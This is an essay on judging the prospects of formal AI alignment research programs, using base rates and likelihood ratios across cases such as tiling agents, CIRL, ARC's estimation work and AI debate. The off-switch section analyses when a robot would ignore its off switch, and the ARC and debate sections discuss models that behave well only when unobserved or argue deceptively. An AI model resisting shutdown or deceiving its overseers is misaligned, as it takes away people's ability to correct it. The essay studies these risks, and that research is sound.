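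Kokotajlo (2021) complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people discussing AI have stretched the term to cover analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, a dislike of weird conclusions and intuition. These methods don't all share the good record of forecasting from a reference class, but they gain prestige from sharing its name. He advises people to name the method they are using. He was reacting in part to someone who wrote that, because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI to general and then superhuman ability), we must rely on the outside view to understand one. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, since the method would work better if people had seen many takeoffs.

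By his standard, most comparisons between a theory of agency and Shannon's theory are analogies. An analogy can still suggest good ideas, such as looking for a limit theorem, but it doesn't provide a probability of success.

### Working with more than one class

One option is to calculate the result for several classes and see whether the decision changes. If a grant is worthwhile when the program has at least a 5 percent chance of success, and the program has a trait with a likelihood ratio of 2, the base rate must be at least 2.6 percent. Whether the base rate is 5 or 30 percent then makes no difference to the decision, but whether it is 1 or 5 percent does. Judging whether the rate is above 2.6 percent is much easier than estimating it. The funder should choose the classes before doing the calculation, because some class will nearly always give the answer the funder wants.

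Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with enough cases for reliable statistics. This works for life insurance, where companies have records of thousands of people of the same age and sex, but narrow classes of research programs are tiny. One success in four programs is a rate of 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 81 percent. Classes can also overlap without either containing the other. If 20 percent of formal programs and 5 percent of safety programs succeed, the rule doesn't settle which rate to use for a formal safety program until there are enough formal safety programs for reliable statistics.

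Partial pooling is a compromise between the narrow class and the broad one. The estimate for a group with s successes in n programs is

(s + m × p) / (n + m),

where p is the success rate across all groups and m controls how strongly the broad rate pulls on each group. In effect, the formula adds m imaginary programs with the average success rate. In this invented example, 20 of 200 formal programs succeed, so p is 10 percent, and m is 20:

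| Field | Successes | Rate in the field alone | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 of 4 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Engineering | 10 of 40 | 25% | 20% |
| Psychology | 0 of 10 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Others | 9 of 146 | 6.2% | 6.6% |

AI and engineering have the same success rate, but the estimate for AI moves much closer to the average because it is based on only four programs. Psychology's estimate rises above zero, as it should, because ten failures don't show that success is impossible.

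The estimate for AI falls from 17 percent with m at 5 to 11 percent with m at 100. Setting m at 20 here assumes that true rates typically lie within about 6.5 points of the average. Statisticians normally estimate m from how much the groups' rates differ beyond what chance would produce, but four groups are too few to estimate it well, so a funder should try several values.

Pooling also can't determine which groups belong in the table. A row of textbook formalisms with five successes out of five would raise every estimate, even though it contains no information about how often attempts succeed. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) explains that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

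Some decisions don't need a base rate. When two proposals in the same class would be equally valuable if they worked, the one with the higher likelihood ratio is more likely to succeed, whether the base rate is 1 percent or 30 percent. A funder with five formal proposals and money for one can therefore rank them by their traits, provided the evidence for those traits is sound. But the funder needs the base rate to decide whether to support any of the five or spend the money on experiments instead.

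## Applying the traits to formal alignment programs

A funder who wants to compare formal alignment programs by their traits has to turn the usual praise of famous theories into questions that different readers would answer the same way. Five come up often:

- Do independent definitions converge? Turing, Church and Post defined computability in different ways in 1936, and their definitions picked out the same functions.
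- Do theorems link the concept to others? Shannon proved that his measure of information limits how far anyone can compress a message.
- Does it apply outside the problem that prompted it? Social scientists took over the path diagrams that Wright had drawn for guinea pigs.
- Did a working practice exist first? Gamblers and insurers were using odds long before Kolmogorov wrote down his axioms.
- Can a result count against it? Turing's definition would have failed if someone had found a function that a person could calculate by rote and his machine could not.

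Convergence and outside use both grow as more people work on a theory, so a popular theory may have them only because it is popular. A funder should therefore answer the questions as of a fixed date, such as three years after the first main paper. The funder should also define success. A strict definition for alignment is that by 2026 people outside the program were using its results to design or check real AI systems.

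These questions came from the famous theories, so testing them requires other cases. Formal alignment work from about 2012 to 2017 can serve as holdout cases because it is old enough to have some kind of outcome.

### Tiling agents

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an AI that reasons by proof could safely build its own successor. They called such designs tiling agents, because each agent approves another of the same kind, like a repeating tile. Suppose that the AI trusts whatever it can prove in a formal system T, and that its successor will also act on proofs in T. To trust the successor, the AI needs T to prove

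□φ → φ

for every statement φ, where □φ means that T proves φ. But by Löb's theorem, from 1955, if T proves □φ → φ then T also proves φ. A system that could vouch for all its own proofs would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods.

The AI can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. That successor's own successor must use a still weaker one, so an AI that starts 100 levels up can approve only 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some partial ways around the obstacle, each with drawbacks.

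Löb's theorem also causes trouble in an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI. An agent can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that one choice pays more than the other, and takes the $10 if it finds none. If the agent proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because logicians count any "if" claim with a false first half as true. Since a proof of the statement would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can prove it. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

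In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues used the same theorem more successfully, showing that two programs will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will. This gave the theorem some application outside the original problem, but the work stayed within a small research community. *Embedded Agency* still lists trust in a smarter successor as a major open problem. Nobody seems to use the tiling results in practice, because engineers now train AI systems, and these don't choose actions by searching for proofs. Critics add that even a perfect theory of successors that an agent can verify by proof would leave out the kind of trust people need.

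### Logical induction

In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues described how a reasoner could hold sensible beliefs about mathematics it has not yet proved. In their model, the reasoner runs a market. Each day it sets prices for shares that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a computer can carry out efficiently. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

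Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. They also proved that the prices of any reasoner that meets it converge, and that in the limit those prices obey the laws of probability. Such a reasoner also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if no efficient strategy can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" will end up near 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has had time to compute.

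This is probably the most impressive mathematics of the three holdout cases. It connects probability, proof and betting, and it solves a problem that several earlier proposals disagreed on. But the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything of practical interest. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to decisions, so it still produces new theory. No developer is known to have used it to build or check an AI system. *Embedded Agency*, written three years after the result, still lists logical uncertainty as an open problem.

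### The robot and the off switch

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, started with a robot that doesn't know what its user wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which they introduced in 2016, a person and a robot play a game in which both get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The researchers proved that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a kind of planning problem that computer scientists had studied for decades, in which a single agent has incomplete information. They also showed that a person who does the task well may teach the robot less than one who chooses actions to be informative.

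The same group then analysed an off switch. Let U be the value to the person of the robot's planned action. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth nothing. The robot can also wait and let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. If U has a 60 percent chance of being 10 and a 40 percent chance of being −10, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

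The result depends on the person's judgment. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to act without permission when e is above 0.4. A robot that is certain U is 10 will not wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes. In 2017 Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a faulty model of what people might want can also have reason to ignore the switch.

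CIRL has come closest to outside use. A leading AI textbook covers it, and in 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used its principles to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. But the companies behind the main chatbots mostly train them on human ratings, written principles and tasks with checkable answers. None of the three programs clearly meets the strict definition of success.

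### What the three cases can support

| Three years after the first main paper | Tiling agents | Logical induction | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent definitions converge | No | No | Partly |
| Theorems link it to other concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applies outside the original problem | Partly | No | Partly |
| A working practice came first | No | Partly | Yes |
| A result can count against it | By proof | By proof | By proof or experiment |

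CIRL gets a "partly" for convergence because Alan Fern and colleagues had described helpful assistants in a similar way in 2007. Its working practice was inverse reinforcement learning, which roboticists already used to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Mathematicians also had a practice of betting on unproved conjectures, though not a very systematic one.

The three cases are only weak evidence that a prior practice and exposure to experiments matter most, even though CIRL had both and is the most widely used program. The cases are closely related: all came from Berkeley within about three years, two came from MIRI, and the people knew one another. By the formula for correlated cases, three cases with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Chance could also easily produce such a pattern. If five traits unrelated to success each occurred in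 just one of the three programs, the probability that the most widely used program had at least one of them would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent. Hindsight may also have biased the answers in the table, since they come from people who know how the programs turned out.

Linking theorems are the one trait that all three programs clearly had, but these theorems didn't lead to practical use within a decade. A funder in 2016 who treated deep connections to other mathematics as a strong sign of success would have been disappointed so far.

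### How MIRI judged its own research

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research program MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". This mostly private work sought new foundations for AI, which would be easier to align and would not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. By 2020 neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project. People often cite his statement as a verdict on agent foundations, but that was a different program.

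Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the work. He also thought it was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline. A year earlier, MIRI had admitted disappointment with its concrete results but called its progress steady, which people say of programs that later fail as well as those that succeed.

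Nobody outside MIRI can properly score its 2017 program on the five questions, because MIRI never published most of the work. Any list of formal alignment programs based on published papers will therefore leave out this program, which was large and ambitious and failed.

MIRI changed direction again in 2023. In its strategy update the following January, it wrote that policy and communication would probably rank above research, and that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to MIRI becoming more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The second reason is unrelated to the quality of the mathematics. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the January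 update. She thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research, and wanted more of that research to be empirical.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Several members have since regrouped at another organization, Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists tiling agents and logical induction among the work the new team wants to build on. Gillen also writes that the new team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying the race to superintelligence is generally a higher priority.

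In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally gave a more favourable account. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. He said that a later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Agent foundations can thus count as a success for its influence on other theorists even if it failed to contribute to safe AI. When a prospective donor asked what MIRI's past projects implied about its future ones, the employee answered that smaller and clearer projects had worked out more often. He said he couldn't offer analogies that would help an outsider, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

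### Natural latents

The formal programs now under way differ in how much they have been tested. John Wentworth and David Lorell want to know when two minds that think in different terms can translate each other's concepts. Suppose that both minds make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, and if either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, the bias of a coin is approximately a natural latent for two sets of a thousand flips, because either set is enough to estimate the bias and the sets are independent once the bias is known.

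In the exact case the main theorem has a short proof. Since either observation determines Λ, there are functions f and g with

Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂).

Let M be any variable in the other mind that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Then f(X₁) and g(X₂) must also be independent given M. But they are equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So M determines Λ, and the other mind can translate Λ. *Natural Latents* (2025) shows that the conditions are also necessary for a general guarantee of this kind, and calls them "a first step". The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

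Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. In the 1970s information theorists proposed two measures of what a pair of sources has in common, and the two agree only when an exact natural latent exists. For two fair bits that match 90 percent of the time, one measure is 0 bits and the other is about 0.87, so these bits have no exact natural latent. This result connects natural latents to established mathematics, but it also shows how demanding the conditions for an exact one are.

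Soares reviewed an earlier stage of this work and was unimpressed by the mathematics, although he liked the intuitions and had once pursued the same hope. One theorem applied only to an infinite number of variables, so he didn't see how anyone could use it to learn about windows, since there are finitely many of them. Another assumed that a small summary of the relevant information exists, but he thought the interesting question was why such summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

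Soares also rejected Wentworth's argument that markets pass up certain gains. Suppose someone offers a market of two people, Alice and Bob, two deals in turn. In the first, Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and in the second, Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so each misses a sure gain of $2. Soares replied that two capable people would accept both deals, or agree beforehand to share the proceeds, and Wentworth seems to have accepted the point.

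The 2025 theorem works with just two variables, so the complaint about infinity doesn't apply to it. It doesn't explain why everyday concepts should have natural latents. Soares suspects that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be very many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind uses will depend on how it was built and trained.

Experiments have not settled this. Different neural networks often develop similar internal representations, and in 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that the networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Critics reply that the networks all learn from text and photographs that people made at a human scale with human instruments, so the similarity may come from the data. A stronger test would use the theory to predict which variables two very different networks will share, before anyone looks inside them.

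### ARC and the behaviour nobody has sampled

Researchers usually find out how a network behaves by running it on many inputs. This works poorly for finding a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a billion cases, or one that an AI shows only when it detects no sign of testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, aims instead to estimate behaviour from a network's weights by finding an explanation of what the weights do.

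A single unit of a network shows how this can work. Suppose that the unit adds up many random inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ,

and nobody has to run the unit to know it. In later layers the sums no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so ARC's algorithm also keeps track of the most important deviations.

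ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports how well mechanistic estimation works on networks with random weights. For a network n units wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because the code wasn't optimized. It could also estimate the probability of some events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect. The full proofs are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

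All of this applies to random networks, which don't do anything useful. Training can make other deviations important, and the algorithm doesn't track those. ARC compares its result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation as training proceeds, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

*Low probability estimation* describes ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that a method that uses a system's structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as more concrete than its earlier ones, and adopting it seems to have helped. ARC published the basic algorithm in 2022 but found the details that made it accurate only after it set out to beat sampling. According to ARC's list of posts, it has also launched a public contest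 to improve on its algorithms, so outsiders can now check the claim.

In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post on rejoining as executive director, Christiano estimates about a 10 percent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He argues partly from past successes. Mathematicians and physicists have found explanations for nearly every surprising pattern they have come across, so he thinks trained networks probably have explanations too. He is much less sure that finding them is practical, and puts the chance below 50 percent.

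The history he appeals to has its own selection effect. People noticed those patterns by hand, and a pattern simple enough for a person to notice may be unusually easy to explain, whereas training finds patterns that no person would notice.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that some facts are brute, meaning they have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write. But if ARC accepts brute facts, it might also accept "this model behaves well when we ask it to" without further explanation, and a deceptive model could go undetected. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now tries to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world. The new answers are bolder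 and "more falsifiable", as he says, but neither side has yet tested them on a trained network of any size.

### Singular learning theory

Different settings of a model's parameters usually describe different models in ordinary statistics, but in a neural network many settings compute exactly the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory from the 1990s to deal with such cases. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly good solutions become scarce as the allowed error ε falls. The volume of parameter settings with error below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ.

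For example, if the error is w², a setting has error below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, λ is 1/4. Demanding an error 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range of acceptable settings by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. With n data points, a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions by trading off

n × error + λ log n,

so it may prefer a solution with a slightly higher error and a lower λ. As n grows, the error counts for more, and the learner can switch abruptly to a more accurate and more complex solution.

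Alignment researchers hope to use λ to detect when a network acquires new internal structure. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ while training a small language model, and found that changes in it marked stages of the model's development. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

This program does well on the five questions. Algebraic geometers had defined the same quantity for their own reasons, statisticians use Watanabe's work to compare models that have nothing to do with AI, and engineers were training networks long before anyone applied the theory to them. But much of that reflects the program's success as statistics. The theorems concern Bayesian learners with a lot of data, and real training only resembles that setting. An estimate of λ also doesn't show whether a new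 structure is dangerous. A funder would learn most from a case where researchers used the theory to find a harmful change that ordinary tests had missed.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. They proved that if both systems argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time could settle every problem a computer can solve with limited memory (the class PSPACE). The same judge, checking a written proof from a single AI, could settle only the problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

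Real debaters don't play perfectly. In 2020 experiments, Beth Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could break a false argument into many plausible steps, so that the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules to address this. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

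An estimator who suspects one error in 1,000 steps can give each step a probability of 99.9 percent without knowing where the error is. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.99 percent per step, it would be about 90 percent. Nobody can estimate the steps precisely enough when such small changes decide the outcome. The guarantee therefore holds only under stability assumptions, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. It adds that going from success in debate to an honest AI requires further assumptions about how developers train and deploy the system.

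There is some direct evidence for debate in general. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that people judging debates between language models about a story they had not read chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Other experiments from that year had mixed results, and debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters could. These studies used simpler rules than prover-estimator debate, so they don't test its guarantee.

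### What the traits can distinguish

| Question, as of 2026 | Natural latents | ARC | Singular learning theory | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent definitions converge | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Theorems link it to other concepts | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Applies outside the original problem | Not yet | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| A working practice came first | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
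| A result can count against it | Mostly by proof | By proof or experiment | By proof or experiment | By proof or experiment |

Natural latents is the youngest of the four in its present form, which may explain some of its low marks. Its mathematical claims are open to refutation. In 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one of Wentworth and Lorell's published proofs was wrong, and Lorell soon proved a modified version of the result.

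Singular learning theory would rank first in the table, but that probably doesn't make it the best bet for alignment. It scores well largely because it is older and began in a field with data. Debate scores well partly because computer scientists had already spent 30 years on interactive proofs. A funder who picked programs by these traits would tend to pick mature mathematics with a new application, and might miss a new theory that fits the problem better.

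### Does a theory of agency need experiments?

Some critics doubt that the concepts in agent foundations have exact formulations, or "True Names", since nobody expects concepts like "crab" or "ghost" to have them. Even an exact theory can have little practical use. The accepted theory of particles covers all the physics of protein folding, yet biologists needed AlphaFold, a trained network, to predict how proteins fold.

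Defenders answer that every concept looks messy before someone formalizes it. Newton's early notes on optics are largely a list of things he had noticed, and only hindsight shows which ones were important. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats messiness as proof of failure, but concepts that nobody ever formalized looked messy at the start too, so early messiness is hardly evidence either way. Defenders also accept that "crab" may be a bad target, and expect better results from something more general, such as how animals like crabs use abstractions to reach their goals.

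The argument over experiments is more useful to a funder. Alex Altair, whose defence of agent foundations relies on the example of Turing, finds it hard to imagine an experiment relevant to his work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. Gillen makes the related argument that AI developers need a theory because, unlike most engineers, they can't reason precisely about situations they have never seen.

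The critic who had complained to Altair about a selection effect also argued that people and current AI systems are both agents to some degree, and that the AI systems take few resources to study. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, it is unclear why it should apply to the first really powerful AI, which will probably also be a messy product of training. The critic thought that how far such systems behave like agents is one of the most important questions, and that mathematics alone can't answer it because it is a question about facts. The critic also answered that scientists kept the famous ideas that grew from first-principles thinking because those ideas later passed tests.

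The critic is right that a theory eventually has to be tested on the systems it describes, but the research doesn't have to start with those tests. ARC began with years of theory and now has an algorithm that anyone can compare with sampling. Debate began with a theorem, and later experiments with people exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which led to a better theorem. Agent foundations has no comparable episode so far. AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, so researchers could at least check whether a theory describes how those agents pursue goals, even if a poor fit would not refute the theory for more capable agents.

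### How far the traits should move a judgment

Suppose that 5 percent of comparable formal programs succeed. This is the effect of a trait, or a set of traits, with a given likelihood ratio:

| Likelihood ratio | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 38 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |

The record of formal programs does not support a ratio as high as 4 for any of the five questions. Even a program with a trait with that ratio would probably fail.

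The five traits overlap, so multiplying their ratios overstates the chance of success. A theory that grew out of a working practice is easier to test, and one with many linking theorems is easier to apply elsewhere. If each trait had a ratio of 2 and all five were independent, the combined ratio would be 32 and the chance of success 63 percent. If the five together are worth about as much as two independent traits, the combined ratio is 4 and the chance is 17 percent.

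The base rate may be out of date because it comes from programs in which people did all the mathematics. ARC wants to automate as much of its research as it can, and Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to work faster. AI could help formal programs finish sooner, but it also speeds up the development of the systems they are trying to keep safe.

Whether researchers reach a milestone they stated in advance can be much stronger evidence than any of these traits. Suppose ARC promised to beat sampling on a trained network within a year, and had a 70 percent chance of doing so if the program were going to succeed and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Reaching the milestone would have a likelihood ratio of 7 and would raise the program's chance of success from 5 to 27 percent. Missing it would have a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, and would lower the chance from 5 to 1.7 percent.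 These figures are invented, but a funder can ask the researchers for their own estimates before the work begins.

Christiano has gone part of the way. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that, if the program is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. To make this a proper milestone, ARC would have to name the network, the quantity to estimate, the computing budget and the date, and say what it would do if it missed. The other programs could set similar tests:

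- Natural latents: predict which variables two differently trained networks share, and have someone else check.
- Singular learning theory: use λ to find a harmful change in a large model that its developers have planted and ordinary tests miss.
- Debate: plant one error in each of several hundred long arguments, and see how often the honest side wins under the prover-estimator rules.

Easy milestones are weak evidence that a program will succeed, because programs that are going to fail will reach them too. ARC's result on random networks is impressive, but a program that never succeeds on trained networks could just as easily have produced it.

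### Predicting experiments with language models

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could learn to predict research results. They gave it pairs of ideas for improving AI systems and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Their system, trained on about 6,000 pairs and able to search for related papers, chose correctly 77 percent of the time on ideas published after the model's training data ended. On a set of ideas about language processing, it got 64 percent right, compared with 49 percent for human experts.

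A funder choosing between research programs faces a very different task from the one Wen and colleagues studied. They had thousands of finished comparisons, each with a score that arrived soon after the experiment. Formal programs can take decades, few have finished, and people disagree about which of those succeeded. A program can also survive many failed experiments if its researchers respond to them well, as the history of debate shows. Wen's system predicts which of two ideas will do better, so even if it were always right, a funder would not know whether either idea was good enough to solve the problem. It could still help researchers within a program choose which experiment to run next.
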